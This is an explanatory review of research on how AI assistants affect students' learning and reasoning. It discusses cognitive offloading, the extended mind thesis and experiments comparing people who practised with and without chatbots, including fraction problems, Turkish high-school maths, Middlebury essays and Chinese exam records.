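# AI assistance and human reasoning in education, scientific authorship and joint problem-solving

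## What it means to hand reasoning to a machine

Artificial intelligence (AI) models can now do much of the reasoning that students, researchers and other problem-solvers used to do themselves, such as solving a mathematics exercise, drafting an essay or proposing an explanation for an experimental result. Psychologists and education researchers want to know how this affects users, particularly whether they still learn and can judge the answers they get. Studies so far have found both benefits and harms, and a good deal depends on how a person uses the assistant.

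Lodge and Loble (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education*, report that nearly 80 percent of Australian students say they use AI, as do two-thirds of the country's early secondary teachers, the fourth-highest rate in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. These figures do not distinguish students who ask for a hint from students who ask for the finished answer, and without that distinction it is hard to say anything useful about how AI affects learning.

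### One assignment, three ways

Suppose a sixteen-year-old is asked for homework to find the largest rectangle she can enclose with 40 metres of fence, using a long straight wall as one side. Working alone, she calls the length of each side that meets the wall x, sees that the side opposite the wall must be 40 − 2x, and writes the area as x(40 − 2x). After a false start or two, she finds that the area is largest when x is 10, which gives 200 square metres.

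If she gets stuck at the start, she might ask an AI model how to begin. The model suggests writing the area in terms of one side only, and she does the rest. Or she might photograph the problem, ask for a full solution and copy it out. Her teacher receives much the same correct page in every case.

Copying is *substitution*, in which the machine does the thinking the student would have done. The hint is closer to *scaffolding*, temporary help that lets a learner do the thinking and that the helper withdraws as skill grows. But if a student asks for the opening move on every problem for a year, the hint becomes a substitute for that part of the work, because the student never practises finding opening moves.

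Students can hand all of their reasoning to AI or only part of it. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a short review published in July in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, describes several ways of doing this. A student might have AI submit the answer outright, have AI answer and then review the solution, ask for an explanation along with the solution, or ask only for a suggestion about how to approach the problem. Cash, Kelly and colleagues expect each of these to affect the student differently.

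### From notebooks to reasoning models

Psychologists call all of this *cognitive offloading*. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, defined it as physical action that changes the information processing a task requires, so that the task is less mentally demanding. Their definition covers both tilting your head to make sense of a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. In writing about AI, the term usually refers slightly more narrowly to using something outside the head, such as a notebook, a calculator or an AI model, to reduce the mental work of a task. People decide what to offload partly by judging their own abilities, and they can judge wrongly, according to the article's key points as listed in *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower* (Neuroscience News).

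None of this is unique to AI, but older tools mostly took over one function each. TIME (2026) contrasts notebooks for memory, calculators for computation and maps for navigation with AI, which can also take over analyzing, generating ideas and even making decisions. Evan Risko, co-author of the 2016 definition, told the magazine, "It's starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours."

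In the fence problem, a calculator will multiply 10 by 20, but only after the student has worked out that those are the numbers to multiply. A search engine will find a page about largest areas, but she must still work out how it applies to her fence. A *reasoning model*, an AI language model trained to work through a problem in steps before it answers, can make those inferences for her.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes how models are trained to reason step by step. Training often begins with problems for which people have written detailed solutions, which the model learns to imitate. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Human raters may rank the model's solutions, or, in mathematics and programming, a separate program may check whether an answer or a step is correct. The resulting model writes out intermediate steps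 and continues from its own text, so it can split up a problem, catch an error and try another approach.

Kempt and Lavie argue that this simulated reasoning is a form of reasoning, though they think it is more brittle than human reasoning because the model lacks experience of the world. The dispute changes little for the student with the fence, because she did not work out the steps herself, whether or not what the machine did counts as reasoning.

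### Doing well in practice and learning

A correct page of homework is not always good evidence of learning, because performance and learning often don't change together. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define *performance* as what a teacher can observe during practice or immediately after it, and *learning* as the relatively permanent change that lets a person remember something much later or use it in a new situation. They review decades of experiments in which the two diverged. In some of these, the same change in practice improved one and worsened the other.

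*The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning* (Rohrer and Taylor, 2007) describes one such experiment, close to school mathematics, in which students learned to calculate the volumes of several unusual solids. Some practised one type of solid at a time, and others practised a mixture. The first group solved more problems during practice. A week later, however, they solved 20 percent of new problems, while the mixed-practice group solved 63 percent, according to Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*. One explanation the Bjorks offer is that mixing forces learners to notice how the types differ.

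Conditions like this, which slow practice down but make learning last longer, are called *desirable difficulties*, a term Robert Bjork coined in 1994. Other examples are spreading out study sessions and testing yourself instead of rereading. The Bjorks explain the pattern by saying that every memory has two strengths. Storage strength is how firmly it is connected to the rest of what a person knows, and retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind at the moment. Current performance depends only on retrieval strength. *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* (Bjork and Bjork, 2020) adds that the easier something is to retrieve now, the less storage strength a person gains by studying or recalling it again, so a little forgetting between sessions can help.

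The finding most relevant to AI is the *generation effect*. People remember an answer or a procedure better in the long run if they produce it themselves than if someone presents it to them. The Bjorks warn that a learner who looks up something she could have worked out robs herself of a powerful opportunity to learn. But a difficulty is undesirable if she lacks the background to meet it. A student who stares at the fence problem for an hour without knowing what x stands for is not learning algebra, so the theory gives her teacher a reason to offer the hint as well as to discourage the copying.

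Learners are also poor judges of which conditions help them learn. In one experiment the Bjorks describe, participants studied paintings by 12 artists. Most thought they had learned an artist's style better by seeing that artist's paintings one after another, but they had learned more when different artists' paintings were mixed together. A student who says AI helps her learn may therefore be reporting mainly that the work felt easy.

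Research on AI and learning relies heavily on *randomised trials*, in which researchers assign treatments by chance so that the groups otherwise differ only by luck. To compare effects across different tests, researchers often give results in *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. Matuschak records an advantage of 0.83 SD for mixed mathematics practice in notes on a randomised trial with 787 students in 54 classes. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the average student in the mixed-practice group scored higher than about 80 percent of the other group, a large effect for a change in how teachers order exercises.

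### The argument for concern

With these distinctions in hand, one can state the worry about AI as an argument:

1. People value some tasks for the product and others for the thinking that goes into them.
2. AI can deliver the product without the person doing the thinking.
3. So a person who uses AI that way, on a task whose point is the thinking, loses what the task was for.
4. The product does not reveal the loss, because it looks as good as before or better.

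Some tasks are clearly done for the product and others for the thinking. A taxpayer wants a correct return, while a teacher sets the fence problem so that students will reason through it. Many tasks serve both purposes. A scientist writes a paper for its readers, but she also finds out by writing it whether her reasoning works. The purpose can also change with the setting. Lodge and Loble call offloading beneficial when it removes effort that is incidental to what the student is learning, such as checking grammar. They call it detrimental when it removes the effort of learning itself, as when a student asks AI to write the essay. That seems right for a history essay, but in a French class grammar may be what the student is supposed to learn. Judging whether a use of AI is good or bad therefore requires knowing what the task is for, and a teacher and a student may well disagree about that.

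Another question is whether people still need to be able to do the thinking themselves once a machine does it well. Few people regret that they cannot extract a square root by hand. Lodge and Loble's answer, in effect, is that critical thinking mostly depends on knowledge already in long-term memory. Someone who never acquired that knowledge is badly placed to judge an AI model's answer. This argument is stronger for some skills than for others, and it gives no reason to learn to extract square roots by hand.

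A student can copy an AI's solution without doing the thinking herself, but that does not show that people generally use AI this way. A student who compares the model's method with her own may think more than she would have alone.

Experiments are needed to tell whether a student loses anything by copying an AI's answer. If she would otherwise have left the problem blank or copied from a friend, the AI has not reduced her practice. Where it does replace practice, Cash and colleagues think a loss of skill is almost certain. They distinguish *skills*, learned behaviours such as doing arithmetic or flying an aeroplane, from *basic cognitive abilities* such as working memory and selective attention, on which many skills draw. People acquire and keep skills through practice. Cash and colleagues cite an experiment in which school students who could get full solutions from AI later did worse without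 it than classmates who never had access to it, while students with a tutoring version did no worse.

The review uses doctors as its example of people losing skills they already have. Before an AI detection tool arrived, endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in about 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months after it arrived, they found them in 22.4 percent of the cases in which they worked without the tool. All the doctors got the tool, so there was no comparison group, and something else that changed over those months could account for part of the drop. Cash and colleagues rightly say only that the tool may have led to the loss of skill.

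The reviewers are less worried about basic abilities, mainly because these are hard to change. People who train on memory or attention tasks get better at those tasks but hardly improve in general. If deliberate exercise does so little to raise working memory, handing some work to AI will probably not do much to lower it. This is reasonable, but it is an inference from a different kind of study. The reviewers also mention that schooling, unlike this training, does seem to produce modest changes in basic abilities. This exception matters because much of the offloading happens in school, and nobody yet knows how years of it affect children.

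The evidence on practice and learning supports the claim that the finished work hides the loss. For many students, thinking through their homework used to be the easiest way to produce a decent page, so the page was some evidence that they had done the thinking, although they could always copy from each other or get help from a parent. The page is now much weaker evidence. A test without AI would reveal the loss, and a short conversation about why x is 10 might too.

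### Could the assistant be part of the mind?

The main philosophical reply is that thinking need not take place in the head, so a person who thinks with a machine may have lost nothing. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) proposed what philosophers now call the parity principle. Under this principle, if a part of the world does something we would readily count as thinking had it happened in the head, that part of the world is part of the thinking.

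Clark and Chalmers begin with Tetris, a computer game in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. Mentally rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Rotating it with a button takes about 300, including the time to choose the button, and players often press it to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to count the mental rotation as thinking but not the rotation on the screen.

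Their better-known example concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, does the same after looking up the address in a notebook he always carries. On their view, Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

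If this is right, it is odd to judge a student by what she can do without her AI. Clark and Chalmers point out that removing the external part of such a system lowers its competence, just as removing part of the brain would. It would be similarly odd to test Otto's knowledge of New York without his notebook. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'*, a commentary that applies the thesis to language models, adds that people have delegated mental work to tools since they counted with notches in bone.

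Clark and Chalmers, however, count an external resource as part of the mind only if it meets certain conditions. Otto consults his notebook whenever it is relevant, can easily get at the information, and automatically accepts what he finds. He also consciously endorsed each entry at some earlier time, which is why it is there, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this condition is necessary. They thought the internet of 1998 would probably fail several of these conditions for most people.

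An AI model on a phone does much better on availability. The copied fence solution still fails on past endorsement, since the student had never seen it before. Under the automatic acceptance criterion, a student who checks nothing comes closer to having an extended mind than one who checks every line and so treats the AI as something outside her mind. But accepting an AI model's answer with little or no checking, which some researchers call cognitive surrender, is one of the things critics of AI in education fear most.

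A defender could reply that these conditions concern beliefs. Gertler separates the part of the argument about beliefs, such as Otto's, from a part about processing, with the example of a calculator that someone always carries and consistently uses. Perhaps an AI model that solves problems belongs with the calculator. But Clark and Chalmers require a two-way interaction between the person and the outside thing, like that between the Tetris player and the screen. A long exchange in which a student and a model improve a proof together might qualify, but pasting in a problem and copying out the result looks more like paying a classmate to do it.

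Clark and Chalmers also discuss the objection that real thinking has to be portable, so that a mind includes only what a person can bring to any task anywhere. They answer that reliable access is what matters, and that brains also fail occasionally, such as when people are asleep or drunk. But they grant that the brain's portable package of resources is "of interest in its own right". That is probably enough for a school, since an algebra course may aim to develop exactly those resources. A teacher could accept the whole extended mind thesis and still set an examination without phones.

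Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, adapts the thesis to AI systems that learn from one user over a long period. Zhao's claim is that such a system can go from modelling how a person plans or communicates to being a part of how that person does so. To tell this apart from ordinary tool use, Zhao sets three criteria:

- *Bidirectional adaptation.* The system learns how this particular user decides, and the user changes in ways that depend on this particular system, over at least six months. Zhao writes this as I(H; A) > τ. The mutual information between the state of the human, H, and the state of the AI, A, is a measure of how much you learn about one by knowing the other, and it has to exceed some threshold τ.
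- *Functional equivalence.* In a blind comparison, judges cannot tell the system's outputs from the person's own. The system must also handle new cases, and its internal representations must match the structure of the person's judgements.
- *Causal coupling.* The system takes part in what the person actually does, for instance by sending emails whose consequences come back to both of them.

Zhao acknowledges that most of the AI "skills" in which people have tried to record their personalities are still static descriptions that fall well short of this. The proposal also depends on functionalism, the view that a process is mental because of the job it does, regardless of what carries it out. Zhao further assumes that every component a mental function needs leaves some trace in behaviour. Anyone who thinks understanding is more than reliable behaviour will reject these premises.

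Zhao offers a useful test for telling a transfer of function from a loss of skill. If the person and the system together do at least as well as the person alone did at the start, the function has been transferred. If the person alone and the pair both get worse at new problems, the person has lost the skill. This test may work for an experienced programmer, who has earlier work to compare with, but it does not work for the sixteen-year-old. She could not solve the fence problem at the start, so she and the AI together will beat her old score whether or not she learns algebra.

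## Experiments that take the assistant away

Researchers can test whether a student like the sixteen-year-old learns less with AI by comparing her with similar students who learn without it. In the usual experiment, they randomly assign participants to practise a task with or without an AI model, then take the model away and give everyone the same test.

Scores from practice with an AI assistant mostly reflect how good the AI is. A test taken without the assistant measures *unaided performance*, which is better evidence of whether people learned less. Testing them again later helps show whether the learning lasted.

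In some experiments with this design, people who had AI do worse than people who never had it. In others they do better, and in a fair number there is no clear difference.

### Fractions with and without GPT-5

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, report three such experiments with people in the United States recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In the first, each person worked through 12 practice problems on fractions and then 3 test problems. The practice problems progressed from sums such as 3/5 + 1/4 to problems with three steps. Just over half the participants could consult GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and immediately get the correct answer. The instructions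 mentioned that the assistant would be unavailable for some problems, but it disappeared without warning before the test problems.

Anyone who submitted a wrong answer, with or without AI, then saw the right one. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

While they had the assistant, people in the AI group solved more problems and skipped fewer than the control group, who worked alone. After the assistant was taken away, they solved 57 percent of the test problems and skipped 20 percent, while the control group solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

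Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of *persistence*, the willingness to keep working at a difficult task. A wrong guess carried no penalty, so in their view a skip shows a decision not to try, regardless of ability. That seems too strong, because people also skip problems they cannot do. The two results also overlap, since a skipped problem counts as unsolved. The figures imply that the AI group solved about 71 percent of the problems it attempted and the control group about 83 percent, so giving up does not fully explain the AI group's lower score.

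The 17-point gap is probably too large, for a reason that Liu and colleagues point out. To exclude people who could not do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. A person in the control group who could not add fractions would fail this check, but an equally weak person in the AI group could pass it by copying answers. Together with a simple attention test, the check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The control group therefore lost many more of its weakest members than the AI group did before the two were compared.

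The second experiment corrected this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. Liu and colleagues gave 667 new participants three one-step problems without help, and dropped those who solved none or failed the attention test. This removed about 12 percent of the AI group and 13 percent of the control group, leaving 585 people. The control group also got a sidebar this time, with worked solutions to the three opening problems. The researchers removed it before the test so that both groups would lose something from the screen.

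In the second experiment, the AI group solved 71 percent of the test problems and the control group 77 percent. The difference is statistically significant (chance alone would rarely produce one so large), but it is only about a third the size of the difference in the first experiment. It was similar among people who had solved all three opening problems, with the AI group solving 78 percent and the control group 85 percent. The AI group skipped 10 percent of the test problems and the control group 7 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second experiment is the better guide to the size of the effect on fractions, and as a whole it gives little support to the claim in the paper's title that AI reduces persistence.

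Liu and colleagues suspect that people used the assistant in different ways that the overall figure for skipping doesn't show. At the end of the second experiment, they asked the AI group how they had used it, with the following results.

| How people used the assistant | People | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
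| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group (no assistant) | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the table cannot show that asking for answers causes the damage or that asking for hints is harmless. Someone who wants to finish quickly will ask for answers, and will probably also skip problems later. Liu and colleagues note that the groups had done about equally well on the opening problems, but they accept that the comparison is not necessarily causal.

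The people who ignored the assistant show how much this self-selection can matter. They scored 12 points higher on the test than the control group, although both groups had started at a similar level and practised without AI. Presumably the people who ignored the assistant were unusually diligent. If so, those who asked it for answers were probably less diligent than average, and might have done worse than the control group even without an assistant.

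The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. Each question presented two short texts and asked how the author of the second would respond to the first. After five practice questions, participants answered three test questions. The AI group got 76 percent right and the control group 89 percent. The AI group skipped 8 percent and the control group 1 percent, counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip because no one could have read the texts that quickly. Only 168 people remained in this analysis, but here the difference in skipping was statistically significant.

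### The objection about practice

One possible objection is that these results show only that practice helps. The control group worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems before the test, while someone who typed "answer?" each time worked through none. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had appeared during practice, and another also contained 2/3 + 1/4. The reading questions also followed a pattern that people could learn by working through a few.

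The objection is probably right about what happened, but it does not make the result harmless. Liu and colleagues write that, at a minimum, AI displaces the practice through which people gain lasting competence, which is what critics of substitution worry about.

The AI users probably missed an improvement that the others made. Liu and colleagues write that AI "impairs" independent performance, which suggests instead that people lost an ability they already had. Those who had mainly asked for answers did score 11 points lower on the test than on their own opening problems, but the test was harder, and the control group, which had practised, barely maintained its score.

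Lack of practice could also explain some of the skipping, since a problem looks harder to someone who has not just solved a dozen like it. Liu and colleagues suggest two other explanations. An assistant that finishes a problem in seconds may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels like more effort. People who never struggle through a problem may also not find out that they can. The experiments do not test either explanation, and they do not rule out annoyance at losing a useful tool. The control group also lost a sidebar, but it contained only solutions they had already seen, so few of them probably minded losing it.

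Liu and colleagues acknowledge that each session was short, about 15 minutes, and that the test followed immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. Participants also earned the same whether they tried or not, so they might have given up sooner than a student with an exam to pass.

### A Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which Cash and colleagues cite, reports a larger experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils in ordinary mathematics classes at a high school in Turkey. Pupils practised with one of two versions of GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, or without AI. The first version raised practice scores by 48 percent and the second by 127 percent. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the first version scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI, while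 pupils who had used the second version did about as well as those who had practised without it.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the same paper, describes four 90-minute sessions held in the autumn of 2023. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam with books and laptops closed. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The practice and the exam counted towards final grades, so these pupils, unlike the Prolific participants, had a reason to try.

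The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Some had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. Others had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints without giving away the answer. Its instructions also included teachers' notes on each problem, with the correct solution, common mistakes and how to respond to them.

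The percentages make the effects sound bigger than they were, because the problems were hard and scores were low. Pupils with only books averaged 32 points out of 100 on the exam. Earlier access to GPT Base lowered the average by about 5 points, or 0.19 SD. That loss is modest, but not trivial given that the tool is supposed to help pupils.

GPT-4 often got these problems wrong. The message that pupils with GPT Base sent most often was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent it themselves, ten times for each problem, the reply was correct only 51 percent of the time. To check whether pupils did badly because the model taught them wrong methods, Bastani and colleagues compared problems on which it often made mistakes with problems on which it rarely did. Its reasoning errors lowered pupils' practice scores a great deal but had little effect on their scores on the matching exam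 problems. The researchers conclude that the main trouble was pupils using the model as a crutch.

If that is right, more accurate models will not remove the problem. Liu and colleagues' results fit this, since their assistant had every solution in advance and people still did worse once it was taken away.

Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and held back answers. The analysis of errors suggests that holding back answers mattered more, but comparing the two tools is not enough to establish this. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but brought no gain on the exam. Its safeguards seem to have prevented a loss without adding any learning beyond what pupils got from a textbook.

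Pupils who had used GPT Base did not realise they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam when they had not. The Bjorks found the same sort of misjudgement with the paintings.

### Undergraduates who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result. They studied 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, a selective American college. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about one of three technical topics (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write a roughly 500-word essay about it. Most knew little about their topic beforehand.

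The experiment randomly assigned students to groups with or without access to AI. Students in the AI group had ChatGPT open in a browser tab, running GPT-4o with no special instructions, and about two-thirds of them used it. The other students could use ordinary websites, and everyone got the same introductory text. All the students then answered five multiple-choice questions without help. About a week later, they returned, not knowing they would be tested again, and answered ten new questions and wrote another essay, again without AI.

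Students without AI got 56.3 percent of the questions right on the first test, which had five questions. Access to AI added 6.7 percentage points (0.27 SD), or about a third of a question. A week later, the advantage was 5.1 points, roughly three quarters of the original gain. It was still 0.27 SD because scores on the second, longer test were less spread out.

These figures are averages over everyone who was allowed to use AI, including those who didn't use it. For the students who did, Contractor and Reyes estimate a gain of about 0.40 SD. All of these estimates are imprecise because there were so few students. The 0.27 SD estimate for the first test is compatible with a true effect anywhere from almost nothing to about half a standard deviation.

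Cheating may also have inflated the results. According to proctors or students' own later reports, about 5 percent of students without AI broke the rules of the first test, and the rate was 12.6 percentage points higher in the AI group. Contractor and Reyes calculate that this could account for up to about a third of the first gain. Cheating is less likely to explain the gain a week later, when the session involved no AI for either group.

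The second essays provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Graders who did not know each student's group rated the AI group's essays as clearer and more relevant to the question, but the difference in overall quality could be due to chance.

Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the learning phase, but students with AI spent a smaller share of that time writing and a larger share reading and searching for information. ChatGPT seems to have helped by taking over some of the drafting, which left students more time to study the material they were later tested on. They also enjoyed the task more, rating it about 13 percent higher than the control group did.

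The gain was close to zero for students in the bottom quarter by SAT score or college grades, and larger for the rest. The sample's average SAT score was 1386 out of 1600, so even the bottom quarter at Middlebury are probably not weak students by national standards. The same benefit may therefore not appear in an ordinary high school.

Students who had used AI also estimated its benefit fairly accurately, putting their gain on the second test at 3.8 points when the measured gain was 5.1. Students who had no access thought it would have raised their scores by 25 points.

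### Augmentation and automation

Contractor and Reyes wanted to know whether it mattered how students used ChatGPT. They had a language model sort each conversation by type. In *augmentation*, the AI works with the student, for example by explaining a concept or commenting on a draft. In *automation*, it does the work for the student, for example by writing the essay. About half of the AI users only augmented, about a third only automated, and the rest did both or only chatted about something else.

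Automation is roughly the same as substitution. Augmentation is broader than scaffolding, because the help does not have to fade as the student's skill grows.

The clearest contrast is in the essays. Students who automated handed in first essays about half a standard deviation better than the control group's, but the advantage was gone a week later, when they had to write by themselves. Students who augmented wrote first essays much like the control group's, and their second essays were somewhat better (0.22 SD), though this could be chance.

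Contractor and Reyes take this pattern to mean that augmentation builds lasting skill and automation does not. The test scores support this less clearly. Students who automated outscored the control group by 0.33 SD on the first test and 0.19 SD on the second, while those who augmented outscored it by 0.44 SD and then 0.29 SD. Both advantages shrank by about the same amount, and the difference between the two groups on the second test is well within the margin of error. Students who automated also did no worse than students without AI, unlike the people who asked for answers in the fraction experiment.

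As with the fractions, nobody assigned students to a style, so those who augmented may simply have been more interested in the topic. Randomly giving people different tools, as Bastani and colleagues did with GPT Base and GPT Tutor, is a better test of whether the style of use matters. An even more direct test would give everyone the same assistant and tell a random subset to ask only for explanations.

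### Later tests and pooled results

Few experiments test people again after the first day. Contractor and Reyes know of two others. Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested beginner programmers a week later, and Lira and colleagues tested people on writing cover letters after 24 hours. In both, the AI group scored 0.41 SD higher, though the programming result was only marginally significant.

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch*, found the reverse over a longer period. In a randomised trial with 120 undergraduates, those who had studied with ChatGPT did worse on a test 45 days later. Perhaps what people learn with AI fades faster, and a one-week test is too early to show it. But the trials also differ in what students did with the AI, and one result at 45 days is not enough to tell which difference matters.

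Contractor and Reyes carried out a *meta-analysis*, an average across studies that gives more weight to the more precise ones. They looked for randomised experiments that compared students who had AI with students who did not, and then tested both groups without it. They found 13 such experiments, which provided 22 estimates, and added 4 estimates of their own. On average, the students who had AI gained 0.18 SD relative to those who did not.

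The individual results vary a lot. The worst is −0.19 SD, for GPT Base in Turkey. At the other end, Hou and colleagues found that undergraduates reviewing construction engineering gained 0.86 SD when they used AI with a structured guide to prompting it, but only 0.09 SD when they used AI without the guide. Several experiments found almost no effect. Bassner and colleagues found that programming students at the Technical University of Munich did better on a 90-minute exercise with ChatGPT but learned no more than those without AI.

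There are some reasons to treat the average of 0.18 with caution. One of the four Middlebury estimates concerns the first essay, which students wrote with ChatGPT available, so it does not measure unaided performance. The inclusion rules also happen to exclude some negative results. Contractor and Reyes left out experiments on working professionals and general online participants. That is reasonable in a paper about students, but it excludes Liu and colleagues' three experiments and Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). In Shen and Tamkin's study, software engineers who had an AI assistant while learning an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code, scored substantially worse on a later test without the assistant. Barcaui's trial is also missing, although it involved undergraduates.

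A journal has retracted a much-cited meta-analysis that was favourable to ChatGPT. Even a sound meta-analysis would be of limited use to a teacher here, because its average would combine experiments in which AI did the exercise with experiments in which AI explained the material.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

The most convincing explanation is that the experiments differ in whether AI did the task that was later tested. In the fraction experiments and in Turkey, people practised on problems that the assistant could solve for them, and were then tested on more such problems. At Middlebury, the assistant could write the essay, but the first test covered facts and concepts. Students who let ChatGPT do some of the drafting got less practice at drafting but had more time to read, which prepared them better for that test.

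People also needed different things from the assistant. Most of the adults in the fraction experiments had presumably learned the rules at school, so they needed practice more than explanation. A student who has never heard of CRISPR has to understand what it is before she can practise anything. The Bjorks' theory predicts something like this, since it holds that a difficulty is desirable only for learners with the background to overcome it.

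This explanation does not fit every result. At Middlebury, students with access to AI spent less of their time writing, yet as a group they wrote somewhat clearer essays a week later. Perhaps that was because they knew more about the topic. A programming study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues is harder to explain. They had 69 learners aged 10 to 17 write Python programs over ten sessions, and those with an AI code generator did far better during training. On a test without it immediately afterwards, they did about as well as the others. If the explanation were right, they should have done worse, as Shen and Tamkin's engineers did.

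The time students spend on a task probably matters as well. At Middlebury, students had to stay for most of an hour however fast they worked, so they had little to gain by rushing, and both groups spent the same amount of time on the task. Contractor and Reyes therefore say their result is about learning per unit of time. At home, a student who saves twenty minutes with ChatGPT can spend them on something else, and field data from Chinese schools suggest that some do. Such a student might learn more per minute but less overall.

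The incentives differed too. The Middlebury students earned a lottery ticket for each correct test answer, so they had a reason to learn something before the test. They also earned tickets for the quality of the essay, which gave them some reason to let ChatGPT write it. In Turkey, the practice problems counted towards pupils' grades, so copying a correct answer brought an immediate reward. The Prolific participants had no financial reason to answer correctly, and 61 percent of the AI group in the second fraction experiment said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers.

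The model's capability seems to matter less. People did worse after practising with GPT-4, which was wrong about half the time on the Turkish problems, and also after practising with GPT-5, which had been given the solutions. The positive result at Middlebury came from GPT-4o, which was released between the two. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another meta-analysis, found no significant difference between versions of ChatGPT or between AI platforms.

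That meta-analysis also found no significant difference between tasks where students acquire knowledge and tasks where they solve problems, which is some evidence against an explanation based on the task. But those categories don't separate cases where AI did what the test asked for from cases where it did something else, and a real difference could be too small for a meta-analysis to detect.

None of the experiments varied these factors one at a time. The Middlebury students differed from the Turkish pupils in age, subject, tool, incentives and probably ability, and any of these differences could have contributed to the opposite results. Researchers could easily run a better experiment by letting students at one school use the same assistant on the same assignment, then testing half of them on solving problems and half on explaining the ideas behind them. If AI users did worse only on the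 kind of work they had handed over, that would be good evidence for the task-based explanation.

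## Study time and exam results under everyday AI use

Even that experiment would leave out most of what happens at home. Researchers would still choose the assistant, the assignment and the length of the session, whereas a teenager at home decides whether to use AI, in which subjects, and what to do with the time it saves. The effects may also build up over years of use, since a pupil who never learned fractions will struggle with algebra later. Or she may do badly in an exam, conclude that copying doesn't help, and stop. An experiment that lasts an afternoon or a week cannot detect either effect.

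A three-year experiment that gives AI to some children and keeps it from others is unlikely, so researchers have to work with records of what pupils did anyway. The pupils who took up AI may differ from those who did not.

### Comparing changes instead of scores

One common way to deal with this is *difference-in-differences*, which compares how much two groups changed rather than how well they did. Suppose that pupils who start using AI in January averaged 70 points in December's exam and 66 in June's, while pupils who never use it averaged 74 and then 76. In June the AI users are 10 points behind, but they were already 4 points behind in December. Looking only at the AI users gives a fall of 4 points, which ignores the fact that everyone else improved by 2. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

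(66 − 70) − (76 − 74) = −6

So the estimated effect of AI is a loss of 6 points. This is right only if the AI users would also have gained 2 points had they never started, an assumption that economists call *parallel trends*. Researchers can't check this directly, but they can check whether the two groups' scores moved together in the months before adoption. A constant difference between the groups doesn't bias the estimate, because it cancels out. The method fails if something else affects the AI users' scores at about the time they start using AI.

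### Thirty months in a Chinese county

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, applied this method to 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12, about 90 percent of the secondary pupils in one county in central China. The local education bureau supplied results from 30 months of monthly closed-book exams. For about two-thirds of the pupils, it also supplied homework scores and the time between opening an assignment online and submitting it. In June 2025 the bureau asked all the pupils when they had first used generative AI. The share who reported having used it had risen from almost zero in 2022 to about 80 percent, with jumps in September 2024 and January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models.

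Because pupils started using AI in different months, Strömberg and colleagues made a separate comparison for each starting month. They took the change in scores from the month before adoption to a later month and subtracted the change over the same period among pupils who had not adopted AI by June 2025. Then they averaged the results. They put all scores on a scale where 100 is the average for pupils not yet using AI.

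About six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18 percent higher and the average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their monthly exam scores were 20 percent lower. The exam scores fell gradually over those six months and then levelled off. Strömberg and colleagues think the decline was gradual partly because pupils had to learn how to get homework done with general-purpose apps, whereas the Turkish pupils in the previous section received a tool that was ready for their exercises.

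Pupils also take two entrance exams, the Zhongkao for high school and the Gaokao for college. Provincial experts write and grade both, and the questions cover several years of work. Pupils who had used AI for at least two years scored 24 percent lower on the Zhongkao and 18 percent lower on the Gaokao. These figures are the most often quoted, but they describe a small group, because few pupils used AI before 2024. Across everyone who had adopted it by June 2025, the estimated loss was about 7 percent on each exam. It makes sense that the loss would grow with length of use, because someone who started in January 2025 had learned most of the material without AI.

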